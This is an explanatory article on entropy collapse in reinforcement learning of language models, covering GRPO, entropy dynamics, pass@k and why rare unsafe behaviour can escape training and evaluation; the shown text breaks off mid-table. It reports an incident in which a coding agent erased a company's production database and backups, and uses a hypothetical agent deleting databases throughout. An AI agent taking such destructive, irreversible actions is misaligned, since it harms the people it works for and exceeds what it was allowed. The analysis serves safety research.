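# Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning of language models, and what happens to rare unsafe behaviour

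## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what a branch is

Entropy collapse is a fast loss of randomness in a language model's output during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the responses that scored well more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics and programming, and to train agents, which are models that run commands and call outside services on a user's behalf. Often, within a few hundred updates, the model is making almost the same choices every time. Most researchers treat this as an obstacle to further learning. It also matters for safety, because developers learn little about what else a model might do if it always does the same thing in training.

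Suppose an agent with access to a company's servers deletes the production database in one of every 100,000 runs. Its developer then trains it by reinforcement learning, and it deletes nothing during training. Training may have made deletion so improbable that no change of prompt or settings brings it back. Or deletion may have been too rare to occur in the training runs, so training never penalised it. If only 10,000 of those runs gave the agent a chance to delete a database, the developer would see no deletion about 90% of the time even if training had not changed how often the agent deletes databases.

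The rate here is invented, but the accident is plausible. According to Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the company's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to its cloud provider (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). We can't tell from one accident how often such a thing happens, and we may not learn much from tests before release either. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a rate of one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 runs would miss the deletion 99 times out of 100, and a million runs in use would produce about ten.

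### Sampling, temperature and branches

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure until the response ends. The policy is the model, viewed as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. A rollout is one complete response or agent episode sampled from the policy during training.

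A setting called temperature controls how evenly the draws fall. The software divides every logit $z_v$ by the temperature $\tau$ before applying the softmax, a procedure that *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes as the most basic form of exploration in this kind of training:

$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far and $v$ is a candidate token. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that higher temperatures flatten it towards equal probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 at temperature 1, the rarest rises to about 7% at temperature 2 and falls to about 0.01% at temperature 0.5. The same trained model can therefore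 show a behaviour at one temperature and almost never show it at another.

The possible continuations of a prompt form a tree that forks at each token. Each path from the prompt to the end of the text is one response, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities along the path. This product shrinks exponentially with length. If every token in a 1,000-token response had a probability of 0.9, which would make the text unusually predictable, the whole response would have a probability of roughly $10^{-46}$. Nearly every long response a model produces is extremely improbable word for word, so the probability of one exact response is useless for assessing safety.

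Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, met the same difficulty in question answering and solved it by adding up. In their example a model that answers a question about the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The first two mean the same, so the meaning has a probability of 0.9. A branch, in the sense used from here on, applies that idea to behaviour. It is a set of continuations from a given point that amount to the same behaviour, and its probability is the sum over all of them:

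$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_{y \in B} \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and the text up to that point, $y$ a continuation and $y_{<t}$ its tokens before position $t$. The deletion branch contains every way of destroying the database, whether by a database command, a shell script or a call to the cloud provider, along with every wording of the reasoning that leads there. (For an agent the text also includes replies from outside tools, so the probability depends on how those tools respond as well.)

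Nobody can compute this sum directly, but a developer can estimate it by sampling many responses and counting how many show the behaviour. Jones and colleagues call the probability being estimated the "elicitation probability" of a query. They found many queries for which it was small but above zero, including requests that the model refused most of the time. Someone also has to decide which responses count as the same. Kuhn and colleagues used a second model to test whether each of two answers implies the other. Against 300 hand-labelled generations, its accuracy was 92.7% on one question set and 95.5% on another. The test is easier for a deleted database, because one can check whether the data are still there. For something like deception, deciding which responses belong to the branch takes much of the effort.

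### One training step

Most research on entropy collapse uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the workhorse for improving reasoning in language models. At the start of each training step, the current policy generates a group of $G$ responses to each prompt in a batch. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 512 prompts per step with 16 responses each, or 8,192 rollouts.

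Next comes the scoring. In mathematics and programming the score is usually a verifiable reward, meaning one that a rule or test computes, such as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then turns the rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$ of a group into advantages:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

The advantage is how far a rollout scored above or below the average for the same prompt, measured in standard deviations. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

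Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely in their context, and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely. When the reward depends only on the final outcome, every token in a response gets the same advantage. For example, suppose an agent wipes the database and then delivers the requested program in working order. If the grader checks only that the program runs, the update can reinforce the command that wiped the database along with the rest of the response.

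Now suppose the grader does treat deletion as failure. If one rollout in a group of 16 deletes the database and the other 15 succeed, the deletion gets an advantage of −3.87 and each success gets +0.26, so even one sampled deletion is penalised heavily. If all 16 succeed, their rewards are equal and, as *DAPO* notes, every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, even if the agent would delete the database in one run out of 100,000.

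Two further devices keep the policy from changing too fast. Both appear in the full GRPO objective, which starts from one quantity for each token $t$ of each response $i$:

$$J_{i,t}(\theta) = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The algorithm averages this quantity over the tokens of each response, then over the group and over the prompts, and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to maximize the result. The probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts away when the algorithm makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. *DAPO* made 16 updates per batch. *DeepSeekMath* made only one, so clipping had no effect.

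Clipping stops a token from contributing to the update once its ratio leaves a set range in the direction its advantage pushes it. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing when its ratio rises above 1.2, and one with a negative advantage when it drops below 0.8. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced clipping in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while training with no restraint averaged −0.39. As the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses, clipping removes the incentive to move a probability further but does not bound the ratio. All tokens share the same weights, so an update driven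 by other tokens can still move a clipped token's probability past the limit.

The KL penalty is a term in the training loss that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before training. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, and the coefficient $\beta$ (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*) sets its weight. *DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning must move far from its starting point. Developers who keep the penalty typically estimate it from the tokens in the rollouts, so it too does not directly constrain a branch that no rollout enters.

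### Policy entropy

To follow how random a policy is during training, researchers compute its entropy. At a single position $t$ in a response to prompt $x$, the entropy of the next-token distribution is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\ln \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Policy entropy is the average of $H_t$ over the positions in the model's own responses and then over prompts. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, whose experiments established how regularly it falls, computed it on each batch of training prompts. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Zero nats means that one token has all the probability.

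For the three earlier options, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the terms are 0.095, 0.217 and 0.046, which add up to an entropy of about 0.36 nats. If training sharpens the distribution to 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, the terms become 0.010, 0.042 and 0.007, and the entropy falls to about 0.06 nats. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of equally likely options, which here drops from 1.43 to 1.06. An option with a probability of one in 100,000 would add only about 0.0001 nats to either entropy. Policy entropy therefore mostly measures how the likely choices share the probability, and the presence of a very rare choice barely changes it.

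The average also doesn't show how unevenly uncertainty is spread over a text. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B produced on competition mathematics. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20% had more than 0.672. The uncertain tokens, which Wang and colleagues call forking tokens, tended to be words like "however", "suppose" and "thus", where the reasoning can change direction. Word endings and fragments of code were close to certain.

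Most of these forks do not separate two branches in the behavioural sense, so a policy can have high entropy and still do the same thing in different words. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens have a planning function, and that many of the rest only vary the phrasing or the order of a calculation. *DORA Explorer* (2026) similarly notes that an agent's responses sampled at high temperature may differ in wording but result in the same action.

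### Why exploration matters

In supervised training, a model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples, so a rare example affects the model even if the model assigns it a very low probability. In the kind of reinforcement learning described here, the policy being trained generates its own training data, and the grader can score only what the policy samples.

*DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simple method that fine-tunes a model on its correct answers. One version drew the answers from the fixed starting model, and the other drew them from the current model throughout training. The two did about equally well at first, but the second was clearly ahead later. Fresh answers suit the model's current state, which is a good reason to use them, but they also become less varied as the model's output does. *Let it Calm* (2025) reports that insufficient exploration in language models usually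 takes the form of this loss of variety, called entropy collapse. Raising the sampling temperature makes the answers more varied again, but a high fixed temperature also lets in nonsensical tokens.

The two distributions above show roughly how quickly the narrowing reinforces itself. Suppose the three options are three ways of solving a problem. When the favourite has a probability of 0.9, a group of 16 rollouts contains only the favourite about 19% of the time. At 0.99 that happens 85% of the time, and the policy learns nothing about the alternatives from those groups. A deletion with a probability of one in 100,000 is missing from almost every group even before the narrowing starts. It would appear in about one group in 6,250, or once in twelve steps at *DAPO*'s batch size, if every training prompt gave the agent a database to delete.

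## How far policy entropy falls during training, and why

Entropy falls fastest at the start of training. Cui and colleagues measured the fall in 11 open base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeekMath), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. The researchers trained them on mathematics and programming problems with verifiable rewards. In each round the policy produced 8 responses to each of 512 prompts, and the researchers discarded prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong. They left out the KL penalty and any bonus for randomness, so the training objective had no term to keep entropy up.

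Entropy dropped sharply in every run and then kept falling towards zero. The runs lasted 2,400 gradient steps (weight updates). On average, the first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the total loss of entropy and 76% of the total gain in performance on held-out problems. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training added very little.

Those percentages are shares of each run's own decline. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the decline in nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Before training, the model's responses to a sample of those problems had an entropy of 0.37 nats. Training reduced this to 0.12 nats with one update per batch of rollouts, and to 0.018 nats with four. This is equivalent to going from 1.44 equally likely options per token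 to 1.13 and 1.02, respectively.

Entropy can also collapse in agents, though the evidence is thinner. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes one practitioner's small-budget runs, in which a 4-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The agent's entropy collapsed at step 30. Verma tried five versions of the training set-up. Entropy collapsed in the first and exploded in the next two, which overcorrected, and only the fifth kept it in a usable range. The scores from these runs are uncertain, because the fifth version averaged 30.8% in one evaluation with 500 questions per dataset and 23.1% in another, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. We can't infer how often entropy collapses in agents from one person's runs with one small agent.

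### Entropy and performance

Because entropy fell while performance rose, Cui and colleagues looked for a formula connecting the two. They found that a simple curve fitted all their runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on held-out problems, $H$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are coefficients fitted for each model and training set. Since $e^{H}$ is the effective number of options, accuracy in this formula rises by $a$ each time that number falls by one. At zero entropy, $e^{H}$ equals 1 and accuracy reaches its ceiling of $b - a$.

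With invented coefficients of $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, accuracy would be 28% at an entropy of 0.36 nats and 47% at 0.06 nats, and it could never exceed 50%. Once entropy is low, lowering it further barely raises accuracy, which matches the long plateau in the runs.

Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200. The typical (root-mean-square) error over those 200 steps was 0.9% in mathematics and 1.2% in programming. At the final step, it was 0.5% and 1.9% respectively. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and two other algorithms, the results from all three followed the same curve. The curve's coefficients changed smoothly with model size and also depended on the training data.

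The fit between entropy and accuracy doesn't establish that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate. Two quantities that each move steadily in one direction during training will often lie close to some smooth curve, whether or not one causes the other. Cui and colleagues also caution that the relationship may not be universal, because other researchers saw different entropy patterns with different starting models or with training data that the current policy didn't generate.

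Jin and colleagues tested more directly whether a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. They added a bonus for randomness that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training, 0.37 nats. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and hovered around that level, while accuracy kept rising. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the model ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for the same training without the bonus. The average across five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4% with the bonus and 45.0% without it. So this model could gain as much accuracy while keeping roughly its original entropy.

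Entropy also did not track performance consistently across tasks. Jin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correlation was −0.89 on a programming benchmark and +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was −0.83 on the same instruction-following benchmark. The ceiling in the formula is therefore best read as a forecast for one model and dataset under the plain training recipe, not as a limit on what other recipes can achieve.

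### Deriving the change in entropy

If the policy's most probable choices tend to score well, training makes them even more probable and entropy falls. Cui and colleagues derive this relationship exactly under simplifying assumptions, adapting an earlier analysis by Jiacai Liu.

Consider a single context $s$ in which the policy chooses among actions $a$. An action can be the next token or, in a coarser view, a whole response. The main assumption is that the policy is tabular, which means that every action in every context has its own logit that training can adjust without touching any other. One update changes each logit $z_a$ by a small amount $\Delta z_a$. By the softmax formula, the probabilities then change by approximately

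$$\Delta\pi(a) \approx \pi(a)\Big(\Delta z_a - \sum_{b}\pi(b)\,\Delta z_b\Big)$$

An action therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the policy's average. To first order, the entropy in this context changes by

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_{a}\Delta\pi(a)\,\ln\pi(a)$$

(Differentiating the entropy formula also produces the sum of the $\Delta\pi(a)$, which is zero because probabilities always add up to one.) Putting the first expression into the second gives

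$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the actions with above-average log-probabilities also tend to get above-average increases in their logits. In that case entropy falls.

What remains is to say how the algorithm changes the logits. Under the natural policy gradient, a method that corrects each update for how strongly the parameters affect the output distribution, the change is simply $\Delta z_a = \eta A(s,a)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A(s,a)$ the advantage. The result is

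$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(a),\ A(s,a)\big)$$

Developers rarely use the natural policy gradient on language models because it takes a lot of compute. With the ordinary policy gradient, the logit change is $\eta\,\pi(a)A(s,a)$. The extra factor $\pi(a)$ appears because the policy samples likely actions more often. The formula for entropy is the same except that $\pi(a)A(s,a)$ replaces $A(s,a)$.

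### An example with three actions

Suppose three actions in some context have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. Suppose also that a natural policy gradient update rewards only the most common action, so that its advantage is one unit higher than that of the other two. Adding the same constant to all three advantages would not change the covariance.

The common action has a log-probability of −0.36, and the average log-probability is −0.80, which is the negative of the entropy. The covariance for the common action is therefore 0.7 × (−0.36 + 0.80) = 0.31, so rewarding it lowers entropy by about 0.31η. For the rarest action, the covariance is 0.1 × (−2.30 + 0.80) = −0.15, so rewarding it raises entropy by about 0.15η.

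Penalising the rarest action reverses the sign and lowers entropy by about 0.15η, because most of the probability that action loses goes to the most common one. With a step size of 1, the penalty cuts the rarest action's probability from 0.1 to 0.039. The other two actions share the difference in proportion to their existing probabilities, so the most common action gets seven ninths of it and rises from 0.7 to 0.747. The ordinary policy gradient gives smaller changes with the same signs: about −0.10η for rewarding the most common action, +0.03η for rewarding the rarest and −0.03η for penalising the rarest.

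If the policy's rarest action is deleting a production database, penalizing it has the effect the developer wants but still lowers entropy. A fall in entropy can therefore mean that the policy has lost useful alternatives or that it has become less likely to do something harmful, and the entropy curve alone doesn't show which. If the deletion is as rare as one in 100,000, the change in entropy would be too small to notice.

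### Four cases

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, extend this reasoning to the individual tokens in a GRPO update. They find that four things determine a token's effect on entropy: whether clipping has cut it off, its advantage, its probability $\pi$, and the entropy $H$ of the distribution from which the policy drew it. The last two enter through the function

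$$\delta(\pi, H) = -\pi(1-\pi)\,\big[\ln\pi + H\big]$$

which the advantage then multiplies. The function is negative for likely tokens and positive for unlikely ones. Combined with the sign of the advantage, this produces four cases, to which Hao and colleagues give names:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls ("exploitation") | Entropy rises ("exploration") |
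| Negative advantage | Entropy rises ("error-correction") | Entropy falls ("suppression") |

Penalising the deletion is an example of suppression. If the agent instead had a strong habit of running a command that breaks its program, penalising that command would be error-correction and would make the agent's choices more varied.

An action counts as likely when its log-probability is above $-H$, which means its probability $\pi$ is above $e^{-H}$, or one divided by the effective number of actions. This threshold is 0.45 in the three-action example and 0.94 where entropy has fallen to 0.06 nats. When entropy is that low, rewarding almost any action other than the most likely one would raise it again, but the policy hardly ever samples those actions.

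All four effects operate at once in every batch. Entropy collapses when exploitation and suppression together outweigh exploration and error-correction. Hao and colleagues intervened on the tokens in each case separately and report that entropy changed much as the theory predicts.

### Why the narrowing effects usually win

Models are more often right when they are confident. On problems that a model can already solve some of the time, its likely responses therefore tend to receive positive advantages, which makes the covariance between log-probability and advantage positive. Cui and colleagues tracked this covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as one action and dividing its log-probability by its length. The covariance was high early on, when entropy fell fastest, and then settled at a lower level without turning negative. It was also larger for easy prompts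 than for hard ones, as expected if confidence is a better guide to correctness on easy problems.

At the first training step, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues propose two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which act only on tokens with high covariance.

Jin and colleagues argue that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of the collapse. When the policy samples a token with a positive advantage, the update raises that token's logit and lowers those of all the other tokens. A negative advantage does the opposite. Most sampled tokens were already likely under the policy, so positive advantages mostly reinforce likely tokens, which concentrates the distribution, while negative advantages mostly suppress them, which spreads it out. Of the four cases, exploitation and error-correction have the most effect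 because likely tokens are sampled more often.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using only tokens with zero or positive advantages, and then using only tokens with zero or negative advantages. Final entropy was 0.015 nats in the first case and 0.88 in the second, compared with 0.018 for ordinary GRPO with the same four updates per batch. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 0.028, 2.18 and 0.038. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast in a similar experiment.

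High entropy did not improve the models' scores, however. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the Qwen model scored 42.7% after training only on negative advantages and 42.3% after training only on positive ones, against 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. The Llama model trained only on negative advantages scored 17.1%, against 21.4% for GRPO. Its entropy of 2.18 nats is equivalent to choosing among nearly nine equally likely tokens at each position, so some of its extra variety was probably noise.

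### Reweighting positive advantages

This analysis led Jin and colleagues to a method called Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which multiplies the loss for tokens with positive advantages by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. They tried three ways to set it. The first keeps $\lambda$ at 0 for the first half of training, then raises it steadily to 1. The second raises it each epoch, from 0 to 1, where an epoch is one pass through the training problems. The third aims to hold entropy near a target of 0.2 nats. After every step, it lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05 if entropy is below the target and raises it by 0.05 otherwise.

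The third version ended at 0.19 nats, close to its target, so the method does control entropy. Its average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 45.7%, the highest in the comparison but only 0.7 points above ordinary GRPO. A rival method that gives extra advantage to high-entropy tokens averaged 45.5%, even though its entropy fell to 0.017 nats, slightly lower than under ordinary GRPO. On Llama, the reweighting raised the average from 21.4% to 21.6%. Differences this small give little reason to think that holding entropy at 0.2 nats improved average accuracy.

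### Repeated updates, narrow data and overconfidence

The same experiments show how ordinary training choices affect the speed of the collapse. One is clipping, which tends to cut off updates to improbable tokens. Another is the number of updates made from each batch of rollouts. Updates after the first are called off-policy, because the batch came from a slightly older version of the policy. When Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen model with one update per batch, its final entropy was 0.118 nats, compared with 0.023 for two updates and 0.018 for four.

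The extra updates raised the model's training reward, but its average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose only from 44.1% to 45.0%. The chance that at least one of 64 sampled responses was correct fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. For Llama, average accuracy dropped from 26.0% with one update to 21.4% with four. But under a looser upper clipping limit, where entropy was already rising, more updates made it rise faster, so repeated updates seem to amplify whichever way entropy is already moving.

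Training on less varied data also tended to leave models with lower entropy. Jin and colleagues grouped the training problems into 1,000 clusters by similarity, then compared subsets drawn from only the largest clusters with random subsets of the same sizes. At four of the five sizes, the clustered subset led to lower final entropy than the random one. The gaps were small. With 2,538 problems, final entropy was 0.087 nats for the clustered subset and 0.104 for the random one, and with 616 problems it was 0.024 and 0.029. Size seemed to matter more, since training on the full set of about 17,000 problems left the model at 0.118 nats. But a model probably trains on each problem more often when there are fewer of them, so the comparison across sizes can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

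Average accuracy did not reveal this. The model trained on 616 clustered problems averaged 45.1%, a point higher than the model trained on the full set, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts was 69.6%, nearly five points lower.

The narrowing was also uneven across subjects. Jin and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty in predicting the text of prompts. During training on mathematics, this uncertainty fell more for competition problems than for instruction-following prompts. The measure is indirect because it concerns prompts rather than responses, but it is a reason not to assume that a policy that is nearly deterministic on its training tasks is equally predictable elsewhere.

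Training also weakened the link between confidence and correctness. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its wrong ones. After GRPO it gave higher probabilities to both, and the gap between them had narrowed. This overconfidence grew worse when Jin and colleagues added a term that pushed entropy down, and lessened with a bonus for randomness. Poorer calibration may partly explain why the covariance shrinks during training. If confidence predicts correctness less well, the likely responses have less of an advantage over the others. None of these researchers tested that explanation.

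### Where the theory falls short

The derivation treats each logit as an independent parameter, but a language model computes all its logits from shared weights. An update on mathematics problems can therefore change the probability of a token in a context that never appeared in training, including one in which an agent might delete a database. The covariance formula has no term for such effects. It also holds the set of contexts fixed, but when a policy changes its early tokens, the contexts later in the response change too.

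The formula is also a first-order approximation, so it holds only for small changes. In the three-action example, raising the logit of the rarest action by 1 increases entropy by 0.147 nats, close to the predicted 0.150. For an increase of 3, the formula predicts a gain of 0.45 nats, but entropy ends 0.02 nats below where it started because the formerly rare action now has a probability of 0.69. So when a rare action keeps earning rewards, entropy rises for a while and then falls.

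Two groups compared the formula with measured changes in entropy and found that it predicted them poorly. Jin and colleagues recorded both versions of the covariance in five training set-ups and found that the rank correlations with the actual change in entropy were generally small. They suspect that the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, causes the mismatch. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but developers normally train language models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step using the history of its gradients.

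Hao and colleagues compared the covariance estimate with their own token-level estimate while training three models with GRPO. The covariance estimate had rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08 with the true change in entropy, and theirs had correlations of 0.61 to 0.72. They attribute the covariance estimate's poor result to a different assumption, that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Both explanations could be right, but the token-level estimate's much higher correlations suggest that the optimiser is not the whole problem.

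These results are hard to reconcile with the close match that Cui and colleagues report. One possible reason is that they compared the overall shapes of two curves over a single run, and both curves start high and then level off. Matching those shapes is much easier than predicting the change at each step. The evidence supports the covariance formula as an explanation of why entropy tends to fall over a run, but not as a way to predict the next update.

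The averaged formula also can't explain why training on only positive advantages left the Qwen model at 0.015 nats of entropy, while training on only negative advantages left it at 0.88. For a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, making the correct responses more likely is the same as making the wrong ones less likely. The first update from the correct responses alone therefore points in the same direction as the first update from the wrong ones alone, when averaged over the groups the policy might sample (ignoring how the loss weights long and short responses).

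The difference probably comes from which responses the policy happens to sample and from repeated updates on them. When the policy samples a correct response, the update makes that response more likely and unsampled responses, including other correct ones, less likely. The policy is then more likely to sample the same response again. An update on a wrong response moves probability from it to all other responses. If this is right, a correct solution can become rare during training even if it never scored worse than the one that replaced it.

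## Entropy, coverage and support are different things

If a correct solution can become rare during training without ever scoring badly, a developer will want to know whether it is only rare or permanently lost. The entropy curve doesn't show which, so researchers investigate by sampling the model many times and recording its outputs.

### Support

The support of a policy is the set of responses with a probability above zero. Strictly speaking, training hardly changes it, because the softmax function gives every token with a finite logit a probability above zero in any context. Every response of finite length therefore keeps some probability too, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. For example, a response that deletes the production database stays in an agent's support no matter how long its developer trains it.

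When researchers write that a model has "lost" a solution, they mean that they did not see it in a stated number of samples. The responses they did see make up the observed support. Seeing nothing still limits how likely the missing response can be. If its probability is $s$, then $n$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-s)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $s$ gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

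$$s_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Wu and colleagues used at most 8,192 samples in mathematics, which gives a limit of about one in 2,700. To rule out a deletion rate of one in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 runs without a deletion.

A token can have a probability of exactly zero if the sampling software cuts off the tail of the distribution. Under a common setting called top-p, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$ and discards the rest. Wu and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and so did Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the other main study of lost solutions. In the earlier example of three options with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the lower temperature raises the most likely one to 0.978. That is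 above 0.95, so the software never samples the other two, even though the model would choose one of them 9% of the time at temperature 1.

The zero comes from the sampling settings, however, and sampling the same model at temperature 1 without truncation makes both options possible again. These two studies counted lost problems under truncated sampling, and the counts might differ without it.

### Coverage and pass@k

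Coverage is the share of relevant responses or solutions that appear in a given number of samples. Researchers usually measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Nobody knows $p$, and plugging in the observed success rate gives an estimate that is too low on average. Yue and colleagues use an unbiased estimator from earlier work on code generation. They draw $n$ responses to each problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

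$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ responses that contain no correct one. Any group of $k$ is equivalent to a fresh draw of $k$ responses, so averaging over all the groups gives an unbiased estimate. With 10 responses, 2 of them correct, and $k = 5$, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain no correct response. The estimate is therefore $1 - 56/252$, or 78%, whereas plugging in a success rate of 20% would give $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%.

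At $k = n$ there is only one possible group of samples, so the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1 and is most affected by chance. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each curve, so on a competition set with 30 problems, a chance success or failure on one problem moves the curve's last point by 3.3 percentage points.

At large $k$, pass@k is higher for a model that has some chance of solving every problem than for one that always solves a few and almost never solves the rest. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 100% on the first but lowers it to 0.01% on the second. Average accuracy rises from 10% to 50%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50.3%.

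Pass@k also measures only how many problems the model solves, not how many ways it can solve each one. A model that used to solve a problem in ten ways and now uses only one can have the same pass@k as before.

### Why entropy misses rare branches

An option with a probability of 0.0001 adds only about 0.0009 nats to the entropy at its position. Suppose one agent has three safe options with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. A second agent is identical except that it deletes the database with a probability of 0.0001, which reduces the third option's probability to 0.0099. The entropies are 0.3576 and 0.3582 nats, but over a million runs the second agent would delete about 100 databases.

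Even this difference is hard to see in policy entropy, which is an average over positions. If the choice occurs at one position in a 1,000-token response, the deletion changes the average by less than a millionth of a nat.

A policy with very low entropy can still depart from its usual path. The lowest entropy for ordinary GRPO in the experiments by Jin and colleagues was 0.018 nats. If every position had that entropy, the policy could still choose something other than its most likely token 0.26% of the time, or two or three times in a 1,000-token response. Most such departures would be harmless changes of wording, but entropy doesn't distinguish those from harmful ones.

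Token entropy can also rise while a model's final answers become less varied. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per problem from several models before and after reinforcement learning, and computed one entropy over tokens and another over final answers. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a recipe called ProRL, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with *DAPO*, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61.

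### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing both the same number of attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more problems before reinforcement learning than after it.

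The most informative result comes from a single training run of Qwen2.5-7B, which Yue and colleagues evaluated on 821 held-out competition problems:

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
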